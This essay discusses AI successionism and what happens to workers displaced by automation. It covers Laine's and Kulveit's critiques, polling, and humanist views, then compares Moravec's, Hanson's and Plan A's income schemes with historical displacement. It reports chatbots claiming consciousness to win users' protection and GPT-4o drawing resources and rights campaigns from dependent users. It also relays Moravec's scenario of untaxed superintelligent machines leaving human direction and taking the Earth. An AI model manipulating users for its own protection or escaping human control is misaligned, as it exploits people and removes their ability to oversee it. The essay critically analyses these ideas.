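Rudolf Laine argued in 2026 that successionists mistake a description of value for value itself. He imagines someone walking in a forest who meets a "forest successionist" offering plastic plants that are greener than real ones and drones that are more birdlike than real birds. The walker says that real plants also smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist promises more of all that. Laine thinks nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, let alone love or happiness, so a machine that maximized the listed features could destroy whatever the list left out.

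He finds the same mistake in people who say that what really matters is complexity. One exact definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. Suppose someone types 1,000 characters at random, using 26 letters and a space. No program can do much better than to store every character, which takes about

1,000 × log₂ 27 ≈ 4,750 bits

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter, because each letter is easy to guess from the ones before it. A 1,000-character love letter would therefore need about 1,000 bits, and if value were measured in bits, random letters of the same length would be nearly five times as valuable.

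Entropy is highest in a uniform cloud of gas, and its opposite, negative entropy, is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. Laine suspects that we can't describe a similar extreme for "intelligence" only because nobody has defined it well enough to calculate its maximum. He thinks Daniel Faggella avoided the problem by inventing a new meaning for *potentia*. One reader objected that they understood potentia as a growing richness of life that respects individuals, not as a quantity to maximize. That definition would rescue the idea, but potentia would then no longer be a reason to replace people with machines. The reader agreed that potentia does not presuppose that machines should replace people.

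Laine has a good argument against maximising any simple measure, including human happiness, but not against preferring a particular machine for its character.

Another reader thought Laine's forest successionist could have made a much stronger case, and described a forest with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, peaches and walnuts to pick, mushrooms that glow at night, and bears that never attack anyone. Loggers have already felled 96% of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast, so the forests people now love are not the best ones possible. This is a persuasive argument for improving forests, but it assumes people will still be there to enjoy them, and succession would replace those people.

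A third reader felt no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since both would be about equally strange. That may well be true, as 10,000 years is about 400 generations. But it is a weaker reason to accept succession this century, when the people replaced would be the grandchildren of people now alive. When asked whether they would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, the reader said they planned to have no children and would rather work on things such as robots, though today's robots were not better than babies.

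Laine's own remedy is a principle he calls territoriality. He writes that people may protect themselves and their place in the world without first proving that the universe is better off with them in it. One reader pointed out that AI companies could claim the same licence to protect their businesses, and AIs could claim it for the whole universe. A licence to defend what you have does not normally include taking what belongs to others, so it would not cover a violent takeover. But the same reader noted that people can lose power without anyone violating their property rights. If a company buys the farmland around a village at the market price, territoriality alone does not settle whether that land is the company's territory or the villagers'.

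### Choosing too early

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that even people who might welcome successors should not choose them now. Nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. People could become much wiser first, individually and collectively. Kulveit would regard a handover chosen by that wiser humanity very differently from one forced on people by competition.

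Even someone who cares only about the total value of the future has reason to wait. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same. Waiting a century then loses one ten-millionth of its value, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a worthless future by more than one in ten million. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about settling space in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

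Machines can help find cures for disease without replacing humanity, so the need for cures is not a reason to accept machine successors. Delaying advanced AI would still mostly harm people alive today, since it might save some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year.

Keeping humans in charge could also do irreversible harm. One of Laine's readers asked what would happen if human government tended towards totalitarianism and got stuck there, or if human control caused enormous suffering among AIs. These risks support Kulveit's advice to keep the choice open more than they support an early handover, which would close it.

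Kulveit also warns against defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treating it as a justification for the kinds that are likely to happen if nobody prevents them. A persuasive AI has not necessarily discovered moral truths, either. Kulveit notes that some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became emotionally dependent on it, gave it resources and campaigned for AI rights, though few people would want that model to run the future. Later models may be far more persuasive without being any wiser.

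### Who gets a say

Kulveit's other main objection concerns legitimacy. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mostly have to use force or trickery to get their way. He adds that people alive now have no right to end humanity on behalf of everyone who might come later, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to get them here.

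The appeal to ancestors is the weakest of these arguments. Many ancestors struggled so that their descendants would keep a particular faith or serve a particular king, and few people feel bound by those wishes. The appeal to consent is much stronger because it protects people who can be asked, though it would lose most of its force if they agreed.

Vox reports that most people are "definitely not okay" with human extinction, even if AI carries on. Kulveit makes a similar claim without citing a survey. The claim is very likely true, but the available polls mostly cover other questions.

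In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. People who insist on "controllable" AI presumably do not want it to rule them, so this is some evidence that the public opposes control succession. However, the 64% includes both people who want superhuman AI later and people who never want it, and the question did not mention AI as humanity's successor.

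*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, suggests that the public's objection may be narrower than Kulveit assumes. The researchers asked 2,507 people, from the British and American public and British student bodies, to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% and 100%. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the victims, and far more of them found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a wonderful future. So people might object less to a succession in which nobody died early, especially if someone described the machines' future as wonderful. Polling people on that case directly would give better evidence than either of these.

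### Religious and secular humanism

Religious believers can claim, as Williams could not, that humans matter absolutely. Pope Leo XIV writes in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity in the age of AI, and that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox quotes this as an example of the common view that people should use technology to treat problems such as disease but not to augment the species. Catholics believe that God made humans in his own image. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, concludes from this that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. If so, outperforming people would not entitle a machine to replace humanity.

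Someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept this, and Williams thought such cosmic importance was an illusion. It may not settle the matter for believers either. In 1950 Alan Turing considered the objection that God gives souls only to humans. He replied that this would limit God's power, and that people who built thinking machines would, like parents, be providing homes for souls that God creates.

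In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue on secular grounds that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that people should therefore save humanity from extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely, they think it might be useful to plan a successor that could preserve and pass on that value. Their reasons would apply equally to a sentient, conscious and rational machine, so the argument supports preventing human extinction but doesn't give humanity priority over such machines.

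Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants a humanism that does not rank humans above everything else. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she accepts that earlier humanists were wrong to deny feelings and moral standing to other living things. But she rejects the further step, which she calls tempting, of deciding that humans need not be part of the story at all. In her view, the mistake was to overlook how much people depend on other life, and correcting it is no reason to discard people.

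Her interviewer, Sigal Samuel, objected that humans have always changed themselves, with everything from fasting to eyeglasses and antidepressants. In a longer extract from the interview, *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days? (2026)*, Vallor agrees. She borrows the idea of "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. As far as anyone knows, she says, only humans have to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently or keep their promises. If this self-making is what is worth preserving, people lose nothing important by getting an artificial heart, but they lose a great deal if machines make every choice for them, even if they are healthy.

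Self-making could also be a reason to let people build their successors, since a society might freely choose to do so. Vallor's view therefore counts more strongly against a succession that a few companies impose, or that people drift into, than against one that people deliberately choose. She would be glad to share the planet with many more kinds of minds and has no principled reason to think a machine mind is impossible, but she considers Claude a language model built to play the part of one. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she also objects to calling AI "superhuman", because the word implicitly erases what is most important about being human.

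Samuel pressed Vallor for a hopeful vision that could compete with promises of transcendence. Vallor answered that survival is a hopeful vision for beings whose future is under threat, and that people who are safe and fed will think of grander things themselves. She may be right, but her answer will not excite someone who has just heard Faggella promise unimaginable kinds of bliss.

### Why the idea appeals to AI builders

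Kulveit bases his prediction that successionism will spread on a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. On this theory, clashing beliefs cause discomfort, so an idea that removes the clash is attractive whether or not it is true.

Believing that machines are humanity's rightful heirs can resolve AI developers' conflicting feelings about their work. An engineer may know the arguments that AI could kill everyone, yet spend her days making it more capable and think of herself as a good person. She may also be sad that machines will soon surpass everything she is proud of, though she grew up believing that technology usually makes life better. If she decides that machines should succeed us, she can see her work as heroic, history as on her side and the future as good. Kulveit adds that chatbots may help spread the idea, because those that claim to be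 conscious can win users' protection.

Other critics offer different explanations. Laine blames, among other things, scientists' near-religious reverence for mathematics, which makes the human world look messy and inferior. Vallor points to loneliness and the breakdown of communities, which have left people with little faith in one another.

A reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse your opponents before answering their arguments. The reader thought Kulveit could have written much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they also get to be heroes and their beliefs also give meaning to their work. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom, and had notes on the subject. He conceded that he could have used several ideologies as examples, but said that readers tend to miss the point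 of an abstract account without a concrete case.

The objection is right about the order of the essay, which puts the counter-arguments in an appendix, but it does not refute Kulveit's explanation. The explanation has a different problem, which is that it fits the facts too easily. Kulveit expects the conflict to be strongest among people close to the most advanced AI, so successionism should be most common there. But people who already liked the idea of machine heirs may be more likely to take those jobs. An engineer in distress could also find relief in other ways that Kulveit mentions, such as telling herself that the risk is low or that it is better if the good guys get there first. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask engineers what they believe before they join an AI company and again a few years later.

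## What happens to the people displaced

A bookkeeper who loses her job to software still has to pay rent, whether or not machines deserve to inherit the future. Most people who welcome a machine-run economy expect it to be rich enough to support her. Whether it would support her depends on what displaced people would live on, who would pay for it, what would make the payers continue, and who would be left out.

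### Moravec's pension from birth

Hans Moravec saw early on that an automated economy could produce plenty that people couldn't afford to buy. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he imagines robots making the food and goods while people earn a living by amusing one another. Today a farm worker who buys a haircut gives the barber money to buy food. Robots don't buy haircuts, so money would pile up in the robot companies. In the extreme case, the companies would fill warehouses with food that nobody could afford.

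Moravec proposed taxing robot companies and paying everyone a pension. America's Social Security system moves money from workers to retired people, and he expected it to need subsidies from general taxation. Governments could fund the subsidies by taxing robot companies, and gradually lower the retirement age to zero. He also mentioned an alternative from James Albus, a government automation expert, who wanted to give all citizens shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

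Voters would enforce the payments. Robots could not vote, and protecting the pension would become people's main political task. Engineers would also build company law into the robot companies' software, including clauses that made law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the law. When the interviewer objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, Platt reports in *Superhumanism*. Moravec thought everything would depend on how well people wrote the rules.

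Moravec's own forecasts are a reason to doubt that voters could do this job. He expects companies to study human psychology until they can steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Such companies could probably also persuade their customers to vote for lower company taxes.

The companies could also move. Moravec expects communities that tax too heavily to drive them away, and he suggests that poor countries could attract them with lower taxes. If every country lowered its taxes, there would be little left to pay out. Moravec answers in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that international rules could require robot companies to pay taxes to the people of any country where they settle. More than 135 countries and territories tried something similar in 2021, when they agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large companies. But in January 2026 they exempted American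 multinationals from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

The scheme finally breaks down in space. The taxes that pay for everyone's retirement would be high for large or dangerous plants, which would push companies to move their research off the Earth. This causes no trouble while a parent company controls the work and pays its taxes, but if the parent went bankrupt, it would leave behind what Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would pay no tax and would change themselves without direction from human voters. Competition would make them develop much faster than machines on Earth, and eventually they would want the Earth's resources too. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

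Some people would do badly even before then. Moravec's models for a contented, workless society are Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do. Foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and cannot vote there. If robots replaced them, they would lose their wages and have no claim on the Kuwaiti pension. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment.

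### Hanson's investors

Robin Hanson expects people to live on investments instead of wages. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that cheap copying of uploaded minds would drive wages down but make people who owned capital rich. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting economy in detail. Hanson thinks this economy of brain emulations, or "ems", might double in size about every month. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but they would start out owning most of the capital.

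If savings grew as fast as that economy, $10,000 would become

10,000 × 2¹² ≈ $41 million

after a year. Somebody with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson says plainly that such people would depend on insurance, charity, relatives or the government, and that some could starve.

He responds to worries about them by saying that people can prepare, and has proposed insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. For example, a bank could split a $100 share into two tickets. One entitles its holder to the share if robots have taken most jobs by 2050, and the other if they have not. If investors put the chance at 10% and expect the share to be worth the same either way, the first ticket costs about $10. This is a clever way to buy protection while few people think they need it. But a family that spends its whole income on rent and food cannot spare $10, so a government would have to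 buy the tickets for such families.

The other worry is that ems would take what humans own. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. He thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them through the same laws they used among themselves.

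Nick Bostrom's doubt about whether powerful neighbours would keep respecting property applies here too. A society can also take one group's property without weakening everyone else's property rights. In 1942 the American government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, and many lost their farms and shops, but the law still protected other Americans' property. Hanson's case is stronger for ems than for designed AI, because ems who expected to retire would want laws that protected the retired. But an em running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through a thousand years each calendar year, and few property rights from a thousand years ago still hold.

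Critics also object that Hanson's future sounds grim. He answers that he set out to predict it, not recommend it, and that most ems might find their lives worth living. Even if they do, that would not help humans who starve.

### A citizen's dividend

The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China would give displaced people an income. Companies would need permits to use computing power and robots, and the American government would pay out most of the fees as a "citizen's dividend". By 2033, 60 million AI agents would be running continuously at 20 times human speed, which is like adding 1.2 billion people who never sleep, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*.

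| | At first | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Each American adult | $45,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Each adult elsewhere, except in China | $1,200 a year | $10,000 a year |
| American payment ÷ foreign payment | 38 | 100 |

China is missing because, under the plan, it would have a similar boom. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives different figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

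The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each one $45,000 would cost $12 trillion a year, well over current federal spending. Paying each one $1 million would cost $270 trillion, more than twice what the world now produces. In Benzinga's figures, the dividend grows 22-fold between 2032 and 2035. An economy that doubled every year would grow only eightfold in that time, so the dividend's share of the economy would also have to rise rapidly.

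Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #14* reports that the plan assumes 50% growth in 2032 and treats work that people want other people to do as a negligible part of output. It also reports that Google DeepMind's Seb Krier doubts this growth and doubts that permit fees alone could pay for so much welfare.

The plan has a better way of collecting money than Moravec's. Nearly all advanced chips would be in licensed data centres that both governments inspect, so a company that refused to pay could lose its computers. It is less clear what would make the government keep paying citizens. Alexander admits that readers may doubt the political will, but says the hope is that trustworthy AI forecasters would convince voters that the alternatives are worse. According to the Japanese publisher ITmedia, the plan predicts that without it, people who lose their jobs would also lose their political influence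 and depend on a few rulers.

Side by side, the three accounts look like this:

| | What people live on | Who pays | What enforces it | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | A pension from birth | Robot companies | Voters, and laws built into the companies | People who cannot vote where the companies pay tax |
| Hanson | Savings and insurance | The companies and tenants that use people's capital | Property law | People with no assets and nobody to help them |
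| Plan A | A dividend | Companies that need permits | Control of the data centres | People outside the United States and China, who get far less |

Proposals already before American politicians are much smaller. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million into a publicly owned fund, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that dividends of 5% would pay every American $1,000 a year, or less than $3 a day. In April 2026 OpenAI also suggested a public wealth fund and higher taxes on automated production, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI proposes AI driven economic change including robot taxes, public wealth funds* (2026).

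Windfall Trust's newsletter reports that Anthropic would tie the help people get to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, they would get investment accounts and insurance against lower wages. At 10%, they would get longer unemployment benefits, and if the rate rose above its historical peaks, something closer to a basic income. But the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it may miss graduates who give up before finding a first job. The newsletter therefore suggests watching hiring and the share of people in the workforce instead.

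### A tenth of a much larger economy

Simple arithmetic makes all these schemes look affordable. The world now produces about $14,000 worth of goods and services per person each year. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone $14,000 a year. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% would be enough.

How much tax this takes depends on how much of the economy consists of AI profits. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) considers a basic income that costs 11% of national output, which in the United States would be about $10,000 per person. If the government collects a share *t* of AI profits, and those profits are a share *p* of output, it needs

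t × p = 0.11

With a public share of 15%, which the paper gives as the current figure, AI profits would have to make up 73% of the economy to pay for the basic income. In the paper's model, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for this to happen. With a public share of 33%, AI profits would need to make up only a third of the economy, and AI would have to be about half as productive as in the 15% case.

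Governments might also have to change what they tax. Britské listy's *Pokud umělá inteligence nahradí lidskou práci, kdo rozhodne o tom* (2026) describes a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to replace lost wage taxes, at first, with taxes on consumption. Later, if machines reinvested most of what they produced, human consumption would be too small a part of the economy to bring in much revenue, and governments would have to tax capital instead. Owners might then move their capital abroad, as opponents of robot taxes often warn.

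Even a generous payment may not cover basic needs. Suppose somebody receives $14,000 and spends $6,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If machines compete for the same land and power, and those things become four times as expensive, they will cost $24,000. The person could not afford them even if entertainment were free and medicine nearly free.

*Job-Less Utopia* sensibly proposes to solve this by taxing the value of land. If a government collected the increase in rents and paid it out equally, people's income would rise along with their rent. The book predicts that voters would insist on such measures, because the displaced would be a majority, and that the threat of unrest would persuade reluctant owners. A commenter replies that the owners could build robot armies. This is the problem of rulers who no longer need their citizens, and a larger economy would not solve it.

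Even now, the world does not always pay for help it could easily afford. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* estimates that reducing extreme poverty to below 1% of the population would cost about 0.3% of the world's output, yet hundreds of millions of people are still extremely poor.

In a more encouraging case, Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money, and residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the government did not have to pay the amount set by the formula in the law. Alaskans still get a dividend, but its size now depends on each year's budget negotiations.

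### Who owns the machines

If governments paid nothing, people would have to live on what they owned. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's adults own about 75% of its wealth and the poorest half own about 2%. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the poorest half of households in the United States own about 2.5% of the country's wealth and about 1% of the shares.

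According to the same report, the poorest half of people receive about 8% of world income, mostly from work. If all income went to owners of capital and everyone earned the same return, their share would fall to 2%. Their income would return to its current level once the economy had grown fourfold, and would be two and a half times that after tenfold growth. This is fairly hopeful, but it is only an average. Some of the poorest half own a house or a field, but others have only debts and would have no income however much the economy grew.

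The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the gap to keep widening. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) they argue that the need for human labour has so far limited inequality, because owners who built more machines also bid up wages. If machines can do everything, owners can keep reinvesting without having to share the gains. If two people start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests nine tenths of the return and the other half, their fortunes grow at 9% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first person is about six and a half times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

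Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, replied that people will keep wanting things from other people, so human work will keep some value. Scott Alexander joked in his reply about everyone ending up with a moon, but he also argued that ordinary people would be astonishingly rich if the richest people gave away even a small part of their enormous wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the essay assumes humans would still own anything once machines ran the economy.

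If Thompson is right, the problem would be less severe, but people whose work nobody wanted would still face it. Alexander may be right about what a small gift could do, but the recipients could not demand it. Mowshowitz's objection is the most serious, though it applies equally to Hanson's plan for people to live on investments. A worldwide tax would also be difficult, because capital from everywhere else could move to any large country that stayed out.

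### Countries without AI companies

The countries most exposed to disruption from AI often lack the tax revenue to help people who lose their jobs, according to Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution*. *The Global Justice Platform* (2026) puts average income in sub-Saharan Africa at about €280 a month in 2025, compared with €4,000 to €4,500 in Europe and North America.

Low-income countries could not make up the difference themselves. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) cites an estimate that a basic income at the national poverty line would cost them, on average, 79% of GDP. In eight countries it would cost more than the entire GDP. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by offering foreign buyers cheap labour, but Trammell and Patel expect that this will no longer work once machines are even cheaper.

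Plan A's $1,200 a year would therefore mean a great deal to a farmer in Malawi. Paying it to 4 billion people would cost the American government $4.8 trillion a year, about 23 times the official aid that all the main donor countries gave in 2024. A commenter on *Job-Less Utopia* explains that Plan A makes the foreign dividend smaller only to keep its scenario plausible. That is realistic about American voters, whose government closed its main aid agency in 2025. But the people with the least say over AI would then depend on an American election in which they could not vote.

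### What happened to people displaced before

Britain's hand-loom weavers are among the best-known people to have lost their trade to machines. Machine spinning first made them prosperous, because cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and many people joined the trade. In the cotton town of Bolton, a weaver earned about 25 shillings a week in 1805, 9 shillings in 1820 and 5 shillings and 6 pence in 1830. Food prices fell too, but by much less. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, so the early fall in wages came mostly from an excess of weavers and weak trade. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and competition from them kept the weavers from recovering. The number of hand-loom weavers in cotton fell from some 240,000 around 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850.

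Cotton cloth became cheap for everyone, but the weavers got almost nothing. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. In 1841 a royal commission concluded that they should be told to leave the trade, which was reasonable advice for their children but of little use to a weaver of fifty. Conditions in the new industrial towns were also terrible. Westenberg's *A soft-landing manual for the second gilded age* puts life expectancy in Manchester at around 25 for several decades, an average lowered by the number of children who died.

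Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms shrank with similar workers who kept theirs. Six years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that, over 20 years, a mass layoff cost American men on average 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when it happened, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For somebody earning $60,000, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000.

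Displacement also shortens lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If the effect lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Firms laid off these men in large groups, so poor health is unlikely to explain why most of them lost their jobs.

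The men whose earnings fell most tended to have the largest increases in mortality, which suggests that a good dividend would prevent some of these deaths, though perhaps not all. Even in Denmark, which has some of the world's most generous benefits, Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012) found more deaths, including suicides and alcohol-related deaths, among workers after their plants closed.

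These studies cover people who lost jobs while most of their neighbours kept theirs. If machines took nearly all work, displaced people would have no new job to move to, so they would lose much more pay. They might feel less ashamed, because nobody could blame them for being out of work.

### Money without work

Moravec did not expect people to miss their jobs. He thought that their hunter-gatherer past had prepared them well for life as the idle rich, and that calling the payment a pension would give it the right meaning. Some evidence supports the second idea. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though their daily lives and incomes hardly changed. The researchers' explanation was that retirees are no longer failing to meet society's expectation that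 they work.

Unearned money also seems to make people happier if there is enough of it. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Smaller sums had more limited effects in a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, which gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50. Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* reports that the larger payments let people spend more on food and housing and only slightly reduced their working hours, but did not significantly improve their physical health.

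Neither group had lost the option of working, but almost everyone in the Austrian village of Marienthal lost it when the textile factory closed in 1930. The sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having far more free time, and that men walked more slowly down the street. The villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty.

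An experiment in Bangladesh came closer to separating the effects of work from those of income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others about the same amount of money without work. The work improved people's mental health far more than the cash did, and about two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugee camps offer very little else to do, so people without jobs might fare much better in a rich society with clubs, sports and universities. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a dividend would replace everything a job provides.

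Status is harder to hand out than money, since not everybody can have more of it than average. Michael Marmot and colleagues followed male British civil servants from the late 1960s and found that men in the lowest grades died at about three times the rate of those in the highest, though none of them were destitute. Smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference. Low status may have caused some of the rest, but so may childhood circumstances or earlier illness. If low status did contribute, people who lived comfortably on payments from a few owners could still suffer from it.

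### Whose gains count

According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison was unfair, because Moravec wanted to give everyone a pension. But while Moravec was sure of the astronomical wealth, he was much vaguer about people's right to refuse this kind of progress. When Platt asked about those who did not want it, Moravec said that they would get used to it and should enjoy it.

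Moravec's *Robot* (1999) alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Joy pointed out that in the same book Moravec expects humans to lose to superior competitors, as other species have, and relies on laws to keep the robot industries cooperative in the meantime. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies instead. The 2026 Britské listy article calls Altman's promise of immense wealth a risky assumption for nearly everyone but Altman and his fellow technology oligarchs, and asks who would decide how much ordinary people may consume.

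These critics all object that optimists can judge a future splendid because machines flourish in it, or because the average person is rich, even if people now alive lose their homes. A footnote in Plan A, which a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, says that the average human's real wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. If 100 people have $10,000 each and one of them ends up with $200 million while the others lose everything, their average wealth has also grown 200-fold. Plan A includes a dividend to prevent this, but a forecast that gives only an average doesn't show whether people like the bookkeeper share in the gains.

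In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually did so. The power loom easily passes that test, although nobody compensated the weavers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) studied American towns that lost work to Chinese imports and found that extra government benefits replaced only about a tenth of the lost income. In 2022 Congress let the main programme for workers displaced by trade begin to shut down.

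The best reply is that the weavers lived in a poor country where hardly any of them could vote. Rich democracies now spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so they already have the means to support people who don't work. If machines multiplied that output, governments could support everyone without making anybody poorer than today. Stopping the machines would also harm people, including those who will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. And Moravec, Hanson and the AI Futures Project did consider the displaced, even if their answers have gaps.

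This is a strong reply for citizens of rich democracies, as long as their votes still count. It is much weaker for a garment worker in Bangladesh, whose government has no AI companies to tax. It also leaves open when the money would arrive. Britain did eventually provide for people who could no longer earn a living, but it paid its first state pensions, to people over seventy, in January 1909. That was about 89 years after weavers' wages in Bolton fell to 9 shillings, and the adults who were weaving then had almost certainly died.
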